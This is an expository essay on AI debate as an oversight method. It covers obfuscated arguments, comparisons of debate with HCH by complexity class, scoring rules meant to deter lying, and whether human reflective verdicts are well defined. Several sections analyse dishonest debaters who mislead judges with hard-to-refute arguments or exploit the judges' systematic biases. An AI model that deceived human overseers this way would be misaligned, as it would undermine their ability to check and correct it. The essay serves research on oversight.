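Some obfuscated arguments are easy to recognise. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that was known not to be prime, although nobody had found its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because anyone who could always tell could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice. The honest debater may be able to convince the judge that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors, and that an unexposed error is therefore far more likely in the dishonest argument.

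The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments. They were long, and one bad step could ruin them, but the same was true of the honest arguments. One honest argument had about 30 parts when less than half of it had been written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a part to side with the honest debater. She also couldn't dismiss an argument because it differed from the debater's real reasons, since an honest expert who relies on trained intuition also has to construct a different, longer argument for a layperson.

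A commenter proposed that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that the debater's reasons for thinking so may be hard to defend, such as a feeling, developed by working through many physics problems, that this approach will get messy. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, but they had not systematically shown these arguments to other experts, so we don't know how often a better physicist would have found the flaw.

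### The ceiling for debaters with limited computation

The PSPACE and NEXP results still hold, because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which can check all 1,000 steps, or 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and go straight to the false one. Nobody can build such debaters. If the debaters run in polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano find that we can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may toss coins and occasionally make a mistake. Any argument must then be short enough for the debaters to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano remark that, in that case, we could drop the debate and have a model trained to imitate a human read both arguments from beginning to end.

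*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post, describes the lost efficiency formally. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps that a human judge can't check, and each step expands into 1,000 smaller steps that the judge can check. If Bob knows which step is false, Alice expands only that one, and the debate takes 2,000 steps instead of a million. Otherwise, Alice has to expand every step, and the debate takes the full million.

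Debate can still help a judge reach conclusions she couldn't reach alone, since an AI can search arguments far longer than she could read. But those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation available in training, which excludes many that an ideal debate could settle. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate or amplification could verify anything a sufficiently large HCH tree could work out. But the tree can use a separate copy of the human for every step, so an obfuscated argument need not mislead it. An AI trained by amplification can't do this, and may meet subquestions it can't answer. Nobody can always tell its bad answers from good ones without checking the whole tree.

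Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. One is to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposed a protocol along those lines. The other is to find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without checking each conclusion by debate. They thought many important decisions would need one or the other, because an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

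## 2020–2021: Whether debate's optimum is HCH or something stronger

Obfuscated arguments defeat debaters who can't search a long argument for its flaw. In 2020 and 2021, researchers compared debate with HCH without this limit, assuming that debaters can search anything and that HCH can use any number of copies of the human. They got opposite results depending on what they measured. HCH ranks above plain debate by complexity class, but debate requires less of the human.

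### Hubinger's ranking

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), by alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, extends the PSPACE comparison from debate to several other training methods. Hubinger again represents the human as a fast algorithm, *H*. He puts no limit on the power of the AI model, *M*, and lets *H* consult *M* during training. He says a method *accesses* a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, *H* has a strategy under which any optimal *M* answers every instance correctly.

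The answers only have to be right when *M* is optimal, and *H* doesn't have to be able to check them. A person who knew that *M* was optimal could therefore trust its answers. In the prime-counting debate, a judge who knew this could accept the answer 18 without counting any primes. Hubinger notes that if we allowed only answers that *H* could verify, debate would reach NP rather than PSPACE.

| Method | Class it accesses | What gets it there |
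|---|---|---|
| Imitating a human | P | The human's own ability |
| Plain debate | PSPACE | Polynomially many short statements |
| Weak HCH | EXP | Short messages, but a tree of any depth |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Debaters commit to records that nobody writes down |
| Strong HCH | Every decidable problem | Pointers to stored text of any length |

A decidable problem is one that some program always answers correctly in the end, however much time and memory it needs.

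Every entry in the table is a lower bound. Hubinger proved that each method reaches at least the listed complexity class, but a better strategy for *H* might reach a higher one. His first list placed weak HCH level with debate at PSPACE, but a commenter soon sketched a strategy that reaches EXP. Hubinger replied that he had been working on a similar proof, and he published the corrected ranking in July 2020.

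Plain debate can't go beyond PSPACE, so if EXP is larger, as theorists expect, weak HCH can settle problems that plain debate can't.

### Why weak HCH comes out ahead

In Hubinger's first proof, the copies of the human run a computer program together. Each copy receives the program's full memory, carries out one step and passes the updated memory to the next copy. The memory has to fit into a message, so this works only for programs that need only polynomial memory.

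In the better strategy, each message is about a single memory cell rather than the whole memory. Suppose someone asks a copy what cell 7 contains at step 1,000. The copy asks what the cell contained at step 999, and whether the computer was working on that cell then. The copies who receive those questions ask about step 998, and so on back to step 0, which anyone can read off from the original problem. If the program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the step numbers have at most 31 digits, so every question stays short even if the memory is far too large to store.

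This tree is about 10³⁰ levels deep. Following even one path down it would take about 10³⁰ statements, and a plain debate allows only polynomially many. The halving trick doesn't help, because Alice would have to state the whole memory at the midpoint.

Changing the depth lets us check that it explains the gap. If HCH is limited to polynomially many levels, it drops back to PSPACE, like any procedure that calls itself to polynomial depth. If a debate can run for exponentially many rounds, and the judge needs only the latest claim to reach her verdict, debate rises to EXP for the same reason that chess on a large board does. The ranking therefore compares a tree of unlimited depth with a debate of limited length, and isn't evidence that copies of a person reason better than debaters argue.

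Strong HCH goes further because the memory no longer has to fit in a message or follow a numbering. The copies store it as a chain of cells, each with the addresses of its neighbours. A copy changes one cell and passes on an address, so the copies can run any program that eventually stops. Hubinger found the same jump, from EXP to every decidable problem, when he added pointers to market making, his debate-like method in which one model predicts what a human will conclude and another looks for arguments that change the prediction. Using pointers seems to matter more here than the choice between a tree of copies and an argument.

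### Whether the ranking is more than an analogy

Hubinger's readers disagreed about how literally to take these results. One commenter argued that they were bad news for the methods at the top:

1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P.
2. An optimal model under any of these methods would solve such problems.
3. So nobody can build an optimal model.
4. The arguments that these methods are safe apply only to optimal models.

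On this view, those arguments say nothing about the models that people will really train.

Another commenter thought this took an analogy too far. He argued that if people could solve everything in P and machines could solve nothing beyond it, no machine could do anything that a person can't. He pointed out that he could solve any logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is among the hardest in NP. He also couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. He accepted that a proof about optimal models might not apply to real ones, and concluded that researchers need guarantees that also hold for models that aren't optimal.

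P is also a strange stand-in for human ability because a problem belongs to P if a fast program for it *exists*, even if no one has found it. A third commenter gave the example of ignoring the input and printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task that is in P because a program could store the proof. He also imagined an AI that invents a better method for calculating the efficiency of a wind turbine. That problem may always have been in P, so the AI would have surpassed its users without solving anything outside the class meant to represent their abilities.

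Hubinger called the proofs something like analogies that help us understand how powerful the methods are in theory. The commenter who defended this reading found the original debate proof more persuasive, because it works by narrowing a disagreement, which is also how debate is supposed to work in practice. Hubinger's proofs instead have people simulate a computer one step at a time, and nobody expects HCH to be useful for that.

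### Finding the steps and checking them

For real questions, it matters more who has to find the steps of an argument. Rohin Shah explained the difference in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by Abram Demski, by splitting the factored cognition hypothesis in two:

- **Strong:** For any question, a human can either answer it correctly herself or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the right answer.
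- **Weak:** For any question with a correct answer, there *exists* a tree of subquestions that supports it. A human can verify every answer at the bottom of the tree. She can also verify every answer higher up if she assumes that the answers directly below it are correct, and she never accepts a wrong answer when those below it are right.

HCH needs the strong hypothesis because the human has to think of the subquestions. Amplification needs it too, because it trains on those subquestions. Debate needs only the weak hypothesis, plus debaters powerful enough to find the tree, so the human doesn't have to find it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes described one debater as having the tree in its head while the other searches the tree for a flawed claim at the bottom.

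A small arithmetic problem shows how much the difference can matter. In Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020), a former contestant recalls a school contest around 1960 in which students had five minutes to factor 8051 without calculators. Students could slowly try every divisor up to about 90, roughly the square root of 8051, but the contestant suspected there was a cleverer method.

In a debate, Alice says that 8051 = 83 × 97. The judge does one multiplication and Alice wins, whatever Bob says. In HCH, the human and her copies have to find the factors themselves. She can give each of the 88 candidates from 2 to 89 to a different copy, and the copy with 83 will report that it divides exactly. Or, if the idea occurs to a copy, it can find the factors in a minute by writing 8051 as 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7² and therefore (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

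HCH loses very little here, and it can handle much larger numbers than one person could. The University of Maryland's *An Early Idea on Factoring* quotes William Stanley Jevons, who asked in the 1870s which two numbers multiply to 8,616,460,799 and thought nobody but himself would ever know. They are 89,681 and 96,079. There are 92,823 candidate divisors up to the square root. One person checking one per minute would need 1,547 hours to test them all, but a tree in which each copy asks ten subquestions could cover them with five levels below the top.

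Now suppose the task is to factor a 2,000-bit number that is the product of two primes of about 1,000 bits each. There are about 10³⁰¹ candidate divisors, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Faster methods than trying every divisor exist, but they are also far too slow at this size. The answer is therefore far above the reflection ceiling for any tree that could exist. But if a debater names the factors, the judge can endorse them after multiplying two numbers of about 300 digits. By hand, this takes some 90,000 single-digit multiplications, or roughly a day at one per second.

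However, a debater that has to find the factors itself has the same 10³⁰¹ candidates to search and the same known shortcuts as everyone else. Jevons knew the factors of his number because he had started with them. Debaters would have a similar advantage if they had learned things that are hard to work out but easy to check.

### If the tree does the searching

Shah noted that the weak hypothesis might imply the strong one, since a human with unlimited copies could search blindly for a suitable tree, just as she could try all 10³⁰¹ possible divisors. This is consistent with the complexity ranking, since EXP contains PSPACE. Debate is therefore stronger than HCH only if the size of the tree is limited.

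Whether to allow such searches depends partly on what HCH is for. Rafael Harth excluded them because no AI trained by amplification could imitate them. Shah would allow them because he expected a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies to look nothing like one person's reasoning anyway. But even 2¹⁰⁰ copies, each testing one divisor, could factor numbers of only about 200 bits, so debate would still outperform any tree that either man had in mind on a 2,000-bit number.

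Factors are unusually safe to search for, because a wrong pair gives the wrong product. Suppose a town asks HCH whether to build a bridge, and the copies read every 500-character text that can be written with 26 letters and a space, about 10⁷¹⁶ in all. Some would convince a copy that the town should build, others that it shouldn't, and many of the most convincing would be false. A copy who reports finding a persuasive argument that the town should build therefore tells the rest of the tree almost nothing about whether it should.

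To choose between these arguments, the copies would have to search for replies, then for replies to the replies, and these searches would again turn up misleading texts along with sound ones. If the copies kept going to the end, they would work out the whole game tree of a debate, with the same fallible human judging every line of play. An unlimited HCH could then reach the same answer as debate, including on questions where optimal play exploits the human's mistakes.

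So the counterargument carries over to persuasive text, but HCH matches debate by giving up much of what made it attractive as a standard of careful judgment. An exhaustive search produces every text, including harmful ones that no copy would otherwise have written. A cautious human could refuse to let her copies read arbitrary strings, but while this would protect her from the harmful arguments, she would also miss good ones that no copy would have thought of. In debate, the debaters look for both kinds for her, and they are rewarded according to whether an argument wins.

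### Harth's ideal debate

In *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) contrasts Ought's experiments with his own approach of studying the problem through mathematics and how people think. The posts that followed define an ideal form of debate that shows exactly what optimal play can establish.

1. The first debater answers the question and gives an explanation. This is a list of statements, one of which is that the others together imply the answer.
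2. The second debater points to any statement on the list.
3. The first debater either explains that statement in the same way or ends the debate, which it must do after finitely many rounds.
4. The judge tries to verify the last statement. If she is confident that it is true, the first debater wins. If she is unsure, the second debater wins.

Since the list includes the claim that the answer follows, anyone who rejects the answer must reject something on the list.

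Harth gives each statement *s* a difficulty *d*(*s*), which measures how hard it is for this particular judge to verify *s*. He sets the scale so that she can verify anything with a difficulty of at most 1. A tree *T* contains the first debater's explanations for everything the opponent might point to, and a path *p* through the tree ends at the statement that the judge has to verify. The opponent picks the hardest path, and the first debater picks the tree whose hardest path is easiest. If the first debater is honest, it wins when

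min over *T* of (max over *p* of *d*(*p*)) ≤ 1

where *d*(*p*) is the difficulty of the last statement on the path.

Harth proves that this condition has a simpler description. The set *D*₀ contains the statements that the judge can verify directly. Each later set, *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on, contains everything in the set before it, plus every statement with an explanation made up only of statements in that earlier set. The honest debater can win exactly when its answer belongs to one of these sets.

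For example, a judge might be able to add, and to multiply by one digit or a multiple of ten, but find 83 × 97 too hard.

| Set | Statement | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *D*₀ | 80 × 97 = 7,760 | None needed |
| *D*₀ | 3 × 97 = 291 | None needed |
| *D*₀ | 7,760 + 291 = 8,051 | None needed |
| *D*₁ | 83 × 97 = 8,051 | The three sums above |
| *D*₂ | 8,051 is not prime | 83 × 97 = 8,051 |

The proof follows the levels of the table. If an answer is in *D*₂, the debater can explain it with statements in *D*₁. The opponent points to one of them, the debater explains it with statements in *D*₀, and the judge can verify whichever one the opponent picks. The same reasoning works for any number of levels. Conversely, if the debater has a winning plan that lasts at most *k* rounds, every statement in its opening explanation has a winning plan that lasts at most *k* − 1, so the answer is in *D*ₖ.

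Under optimal play, what an honest debater can explain to the judge depends only on which explanations exist and what the judge can verify. HCH, by contrast, may fail on a question that has an easy explanation because no copy of the human finds it. In one of Harth's exercises, a human can look at only 100 randomly chosen explanations, and only one of all the existing explanations is simple enough for her. If there are 10,000 explanations, she has a 1% chance of finding it. Harth's realistic example is the proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof becomes easy once someone asks whether any finite list of primes can be used to construct a prime missing from the list, but many people would never think of that question.

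Harth suggests adding an oracle to HCH that tells every copy the best way to split her question. HCH would then be almost identical to ideal debate. On this model, debate with honest, unlimited debaters converges to HCH plus a perfect source of subquestions, which is probably the clearest answer to whether debate converges to HCH.

Such a source may be very valuable. Harth argues that we get better at asking questions as we understand a problem, so each answer adds to our progress in proportion to what we already know. After *t* questions, progress has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)ᵗ, where *c* is the proportional gain from one answer. If *c* is 0.1 for a copy who can ask 20 questions in her hour, her understanding grows about 6.7-fold. Someone who thinks for a century might ask a million questions. Even if each answer were worth only a thousandth as much to her, her understanding would grow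 by a factor of about 10⁴³. That number is not a serious estimate, but the example shows why a limit on how often each copy can switch between asking and answering could matter.

A copy could ask the rest of the tree which question to ask next. Harth doubts that this helps much, because finding the right question may be about as hard as solving the problem. The copy would also have to write out everything it had understood so far. Debaters avoid most of this difficulty because they can offer the best subquestions from the start, but the judge still has to understand them.

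Harth's theorem covers only debaters who tell the truth, so it leaves open whether a liar could also win. He considers that case by assuming that every explanation of a false statement contains another false statement. The second debater can then always point to a falsehood, so the debate ends on one, and the liar wins only if it looks obviously true to the judge. Harth thought that would be extremely hard to arrange. He also thought that a contest of wits between a person and a superintelligent AI sounded like doom, and both reactions seem reasonable.

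The theorem is strong because the format is strict, but the format lets the second debater do nothing except point, so the second debater can't warn the judge if the first starts to manipulate her. Harth thought running ideal debate exactly as written was a recipe for disaster. He gave ideal debate perhaps a 60% chance of working, and he leaned towards thinking that HCH would not be superintelligent without brute-force search.

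### Demski's case for debate without HCH

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski looked for a reason to trust debate even if HCH turned out to be a poor guide.

Demski started from Stuart Armstrong's worry that if an AI searches through all possible futures for the one a person rates highest, it may find one that looks wonderful but is terrible. Armstrong's "no indescribable hellworlds" hypothesis is that someone could always explain to the person what is wrong with such a future. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is clearly true, but he asks what it would mean for a future to violate our values if nobody could ever explain to us how.

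An AI trained to produce defeaters could learn to argue convincingly against anything, including good proposals. Demski therefore also assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own, at every level, in which case debate is a way to find them.

One commenter pointed out that a person must both understand a description of a flaw and see that it applies to the argument in front of her, and that Armstrong's hypothesis doesn't guarantee the second. Another noticed that debate protects people only from the proposals they ask about. If a government asks how much a policy would raise employment, the debaters may give an accurate figure even if the policy would be catastrophic in other respects.

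Demski's judge is more fallible than the one in the PSPACE theorem. In his example, an AI proposes delivery routes, and the human judge approves any route that comes with a word such as "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distance. A debate with one statement then finds a word that wins her approval instead of the shortest route. A second debater can tell her to add up the distances. Demski assumes she will correct her mistake once someone explains it well enough.

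The extra rounds in this model correct the judge's errors but add no computing power, so Demski claimed only that debate would reach something like NP. His judge weighs each claim on its merits. For debate to reach PSPACE, the judge would also have to believe claims about computations far too large to check, on the grounds that a good opponent would have challenged them if they were false. That is sensible when both debaters play optimally, but they don't during training.

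A member of the OpenAI team behind the debate rules objected that a judge who couldn't rely on unchallenged claims would have to discard almost every long debate. Demski replied that debaters might learn honesty in stages, first learning to avoid any statement that a single honest reply would expose. Designers could then freeze these debaters, let the judge consult them, and train new debaters with this better-informed judge. By repeating this, designers might gradually reach the larger computations as well. Demski admitted that he had no training procedure that would reliably achieve even the first stage.

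### Plus one, minus two

Demski also changed the scoring. The human judges each statement as soon as a debater makes it. A debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive defeater, gets nothing for conceding, and loses 2 points when the opponent apparently defeats it.

In his example, a user asks how to spend a $100 bill. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the user may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The user finds this convincing, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first AI then answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the user's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second AI concedes. The first gains 1 point and the second loses 2, so both finish on −1. If the second AI had accepted the kitten straight away, both would have finished on 0.

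The penalty is larger than the reward in order to discourage debaters from lying once they have run out of honest arguments. Suppose the debate ends after any given statement with probability *p*, and an opponent who gets another turn always exposes a lie. A lie that fools the judge gains 1 point at once. With a penalty of 1, its expected value is 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, which is always positive. With a penalty of 2, it is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative if *p* is below one half. For *p* = 0.1, the lie's expected value is +0.1 with the smaller penalty and −0.8 with the larger one.

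Vojtěch Kovařík had analysed debate in a similar way but concluded that the game must stay zero-sum. He imagined a debater who sees a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out raises the debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. In a zero-sum game, a confused judge only means a draw, so the debater speaks up. If the rules punish both sides for confusing the judge, the debater may keep quiet. Demski accepted that his own game could tempt debaters to go easy on each other. He also saw that honest debaters would concede so quickly that they would get little practice at exposing lies.

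### Shah's objection, and what each side gave up

Shah found a more serious problem with the scoring. Suppose the first debater opens with a lie. The second can gain 1 point by objecting honestly, but then loses 2 if the first answers with another convincing lie. Unless the chance of such an answer is below 50%, the second debater does better to stay silent, and the original lie stands. A zero-sum game would at least give the second debater a reason to object.

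He then made a broader argument that applies to any scoring rule based on the judge's opinions. Within the game, honest arguments differ from dishonest ones only in that some honest arguments have no convincing defeater. If *every* argument has one, nothing in the game distinguishes the two. Honesty may still be an equilibrium, but it can't be the only one, because some policy that is at least sometimes dishonest will do just as well.

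Shah therefore thought that debate needs the further assumption that chains of convincing replies end before the debate does and that the honest side gets the last word. From this and the weak factored cognition hypothesis, he argued that an honest first debater always wins, because the opponent has to keep disputing its claims until the debate reaches one that the judge can verify.

Demski objected that the opponent might refuse to follow this path. Suppose the honest debater says that 2 + 2 = 4 and breaks the sum into smaller steps. The opponent says that 2 + 2 must be 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 is one less. When challenged on 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent supports it with another false sum, and so on forever. Each step follows from the next, but the argument never reaches a claim that can be checked. In a debate of unknown length, the opponent can also claim that the error in the honest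 argument lies too deep to find. Shah proposed making the debaters examine both arguments side by side, which takes only twice as much work. If the debate is long enough, only the honest argument would then reach a checkable claim.

Shah and Demski also discussed what counts as a correct answer. Shah had argued that Demski's assumptions about defeaters imply the weak factored cognition hypothesis. Demski offered a counterexample. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of this survives. "Fish" is the correct answer to what he ate, but no tree of arguments supports it. Shah agreed that debate wouldn't answer "fish", and said the honest answer would be that we can't know.

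He suggested that "correct" could instead mean the answer we would want an AI to give if we knew everything it knows, or what people would justifiably believe after plenty of time to reflect. These differ when an AI knows something it can't justify to people. If we choose reflection as the standard, debate can never do better than the judge's reflective verdict, because any different answer would count as a mistake. Debate may well fall short if the standard is the AI's knowledge, because the debaters can win only with what they can justify to the judge.

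Shah eventually conceded that Demski's assumptions did not imply the weak hypothesis. Shah had been treating an answer as correct if some argument for it survives every defeater, which is closer to a definition of honesty than of correctness. Demski conceded that his scoring rule helped only under strange assumptions, and that debate looked nearly hopeless under those assumptions anyway.

They agreed less about how easily people can be fooled. Demski thought it safest to assume that for any statement, true or false, some possible text would be a convincing reply. He hoped such replies would be so much harder to find than honest ones that debaters who had learned to be honest would never discover how to lie. But optimal debaters would find these replies no matter how hard they were to find. Demski accepted that his hope was therefore about training and could not support a claim about the equilibrium,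 and that it would be difficult to gain confidence in that hope. He ended up trusting debate somewhat less than before.

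## 2019–2025: Whether a reflective verdict is a definite and good target

Shah's suggestion that a correct answer is whatever people would believe after plenty of reflection requires that such a belief exist. Irving and Askell (2019) had already based their account of alignment on a similar idea in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They define human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and with allowance for differences between groups.

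The correction is necessary because people often answer badly when simply asked what is best. They have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can't work through long calculations. Some right answers also depend on local custom. In a trust game, for example, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. A community may expect at least half. We could learn this by asking earlier players how much a person *should* return, but not by asking how much most people *do* return.

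Irving and Askell then imagine a person who has learned about all her biases, has all the world's knowledge and can think as long as she likes. We could define alignment by the answer she would give in this state, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. But they are not sure that this is well defined for real people. They agree with the economist Robert Sugden that a person is not a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone shell. Moral judgments come from many parts of the brain, and reasoning plays only a limited role. Removing everything that looks like a mistake might not leave a definite set of values.

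"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) called for experiments to test how well people judge debates, with humans in place of the AI debaters. In one informal trial at OpenAI, two experts debated whether two complexity classes are probably equal. The layperson present sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two informal trials are weak evidence about human judgment, but they suggest that the rules of the debate matter. Such experiments also need questions with known answers so that the judges can be scored. They can therefore test how well people judge facts, but not whether a person has a single reflective verdict about values.

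### The same arguments in a different order

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. This would be simple for a robot whose programmers had written "maximise paperclips" in a known place in its code. We could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence and check that the goal stayed the same. People have no goal written down like this, only a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits that idealisation is meant to turn into coherent values. We can't test a way of idealising someone by checking whether it preserved her values, because on this view her values are whatever the idealisation produces.

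Suppose an altruist learns that a novel would turn her into an egoist, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Should her idealised self read it? Beforehand she would call the change brainwashing, but afterwards she would say the book had helped her see the truth. Excluding the book also seems wrong, since reflection normally means considering more.

Two versions of her might also read the same books in a different order and disagree, because what each read first affected what she thought of the rest. In ordinary life, too, people's views often depend on what happened to them earlier. In Carlsmith's example, you meet someone who loves the Stoics and is about to start a job in another state, so you move there with her, read Seneca and end up with new friends and new politics.

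A small model shows how this could affect a debate. A judge has to decide whether a city should move an old cemetery to build homes, and there are two arguments:

- **Housing:** 500 families would get decent homes. She gives this 2 points in favour of building.
- **Promise:** The city promised relatives that the graves would stay. She gives this 2 points against.

She starts at 0, and she halves the weight of any argument that goes against the side she currently favours.

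| Order | After one argument | After both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, then promise | +2 | +2 − 1 = +1 | Build |
| Promise, then housing | −2 | −2 + 1 = −1 | Don't build |

Both versions of the judge have heard the same arguments and applied the same rule, so nothing in the model makes either verdict the real one.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate the question with one argument each, and Alice speaks first. Alice can answer "build", give the housing argument and win, because Bob's reply only brings the score down to +1. She can also answer "don't build", begin with the promise and win in the same way. Both answers are optimal play, so accidents of training would decide which one she gives. If the designers assigned sides instead, the side that spoke first would win.

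Kovařík and Carey's test of reversing the order of the arguments would expose the problem, because the verdict would flip. HCH could have the same problem. Separate copies of the judge could each weigh one argument without hearing the other, but the copy at the top would still read their reports in some order.

With another turn, Bob could tell the judge that she would have reached the opposite verdict if she had heard the arguments in reverse order. This is true, but its effect depends on how she sees her own rule. If she thinks halving is a bias, she will count both arguments fully, arrive at 0 and conclude that they don't settle the question. If she thinks people should keep a view until they meet a strong reason to drop it, she will keep her verdict, and the version of her who heard the arguments in reverse order will keep the opposite one.

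### Who decides how to reflect

Carlsmith accepts that these differences might disappear with enough reflection, so that every reasonable route would lead to the same values. But when a reader asked, he guessed that individual people's conclusions would depend a fair amount on where they started. The definition of a reflective verdict doesn't imply that reflection converges. That claim is a hope about human psychology, and nobody can run the experiment to test it.

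We could also accept that a person has a range of reflective verdicts. The word "bald" is vague but useful, and some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs that takes. Similarly, all the plausible idealised versions of a person might refuse to torture cats, even if they disagree about much else. Reflection would then rule out many answers without choosing one of the rest. Debate could still have the weaker target of reaching an answer within the range.

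For practical decisions, Irving and Askell suggest that an AI should recognise when a question depends on a lasting disagreement. It can then choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or wait while people deliberate further. They concede that waiting is not always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right. Waiting isn't always neutral either, because if the city waits, the graves stay where they are, which is what one side wanted.

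Another reply is that the person's present standards should determine the procedure. If she trusts calm judgments more than angry ones, her idealised self should be calm. Carlsmith raises several difficulties. The person may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the cemetery. It is also unclear why her preferences about procedures should overrule her other preferences, since both are only preferences. The reply also implies that she can't be wrong about the procedure, although people do change their minds about such things. And she might reasonably reject a way of reflecting because it would make her give up something she cherishes.

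Letting the judge's idealised self choose the idealisation procedure is circular, because we would first have to know how to idealise her. Requiring her idealised self to approve of the procedure hardly helps, since a judge brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well praise the process that had shown her their importance. Adding more checks doesn't provide a natural stopping point either. If we define her values as whatever ten copies of her would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies reviewing every step, we still have no clear reason to choose those numbers over a hundred copies or a billion years.

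In reply to the essay, Christiano defended a more modest version. We could start by removing obvious obstacles to clear thinking, such as the threat of catastrophe or destructive conflict, then let the people in this better position decide on the next small step, and so on. He considered this a useful rule of thumb but not a definition of what is good. After a few steps, the obvious improvements run out and people face hard questions about which kinds of idealisation are best. Even the early steps may favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others. Carlsmith agreed that the process was a reasonable one to defer to.

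He concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, rather than only discover what a better version of themselves would value. They can treat their imagined selves as advisers, but they have to decide which advice to take. Some philosophers also doubt that idealisation is necessary. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, criticises a theory that bases a person's reasons on an idealised agent, and argues for a simpler view that still bases them on the person's own attitudes.

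If Carlsmith is right, some questions of value have no existing answer for a debate to converge to. The judge partly creates the answer when she gives her verdict, and the debaters influence what she creates.

### Mistakes that every copy shares

A person might have a definite reflective verdict and still be wrong. The errors that matter most here are systematic, meaning she makes them whenever she meets a certain kind of question. Voting among copies of her doesn't correct them, because every copy makes the same mistake.

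Voting can make a verdict less accurate than a single judge's. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Irving and Askell mention this effect, which follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, as a reason to be careful when combining judges.

Breaking a question into parts doesn't remove a shared mistake either. Suppose Hugh believes an animal is in pain only if it cries out, and a town asks HCH whether its market should stun fish before killing them. Some copies of Hugh look up the cost of the equipment, others count the fish, and one has to say how much the fish suffer. He asks what animals do when they are in pain and is told that they cry out. He then asks whether fish cry out, is told that they don't, and reports that fish don't suffer. Adding ten more levels to the tree wouldn't change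 this conclusion, because every copy would share Hugh's belief.

Debate might do better than HCH. An honest debater can point out that Hugh wouldn't apply his rule to a person who had lost her voice. If he then gives up the rule, debate has corrected an error that HCH would have kept unless some copy thought of the objection. If he doesn't care about the objection, debaters will learn to win by using his rule. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier that can remove the biases of judges who correct them once they are pointed out, and worsen the biases of other judges. They added that the threshold of judging ability suggested in the 2018 proposal might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it.

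Mistakes can also come from the way a judge combines evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn about "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Debate may not work on these tasks because it has no good way to combine interdependent evidence. If ten independent reports each multiply the odds of a claim by 3, together they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, but if all ten rely on the same survey, the combined factor may be only 3. Copies of a judge who each read one report would have no reason to suspect a shared source, so someone would have to think to ask where the figures came from.

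### Stating the problem formally

In 2025, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave systematic error a formal description. They model the human as a function

*H*: *X* → Δ*Y*

where *X* is the set of questions, *Y* is the set of answers and Δ*Y* is the set of probability distributions over answers. The function returns a distribution because a person may answer the same question differently on different days. A larger procedure *M*, usually a tree of subquestions, consults this human-judgment oracle. Running *M* in full would cost too much, so debate takes its place.

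We then want *M*(*H*), the procedure as carried out with a real and fallible human, to be safe. *M* can handle random errors by asking often enough. It can handle systematic errors only by finding other questions that avoid them, and Hilton and Irving think this is a lot to ask of *M*. They instead make precise the assumption that let Bob overwrite a small fraction of answers in the prime debate. For questions *x* drawn from a distribution μ,

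Pr[*H*(*x*) is wrong] ≤ ε

How much this assumption guarantees depends on μ. Suppose μ covers a million questions of the sort people normally meet, and the human gets 1% of them, or 10,000, wrong. If trained debaters learn to end 90% of their debates on those 10,000 questions, the judge will usually be wrong even though the assumption holds. We could instead measure errors on the questions debaters actually ask, which we can observe from their behaviour. But we would still be assuming that people answer those questions well, and the questions may be nothing like those psychologists have tested people on.

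There is also a practical difficulty. Bob would have to specify in advance which of all possible answers he would overwrite, and that list is far too long to write down. UK AISI proposes a form of cross-examination:

1. Save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after he has seen the main question.
2. Draw random questions from μ and ask Cliff which of them he would overwrite, resetting him each time. If ε is 1%, he should overwrite no more than about 100 in 10,000.
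3. Hold the debate. When it reaches a question for the human, ask Cliff whether Bob may overwrite the answer.

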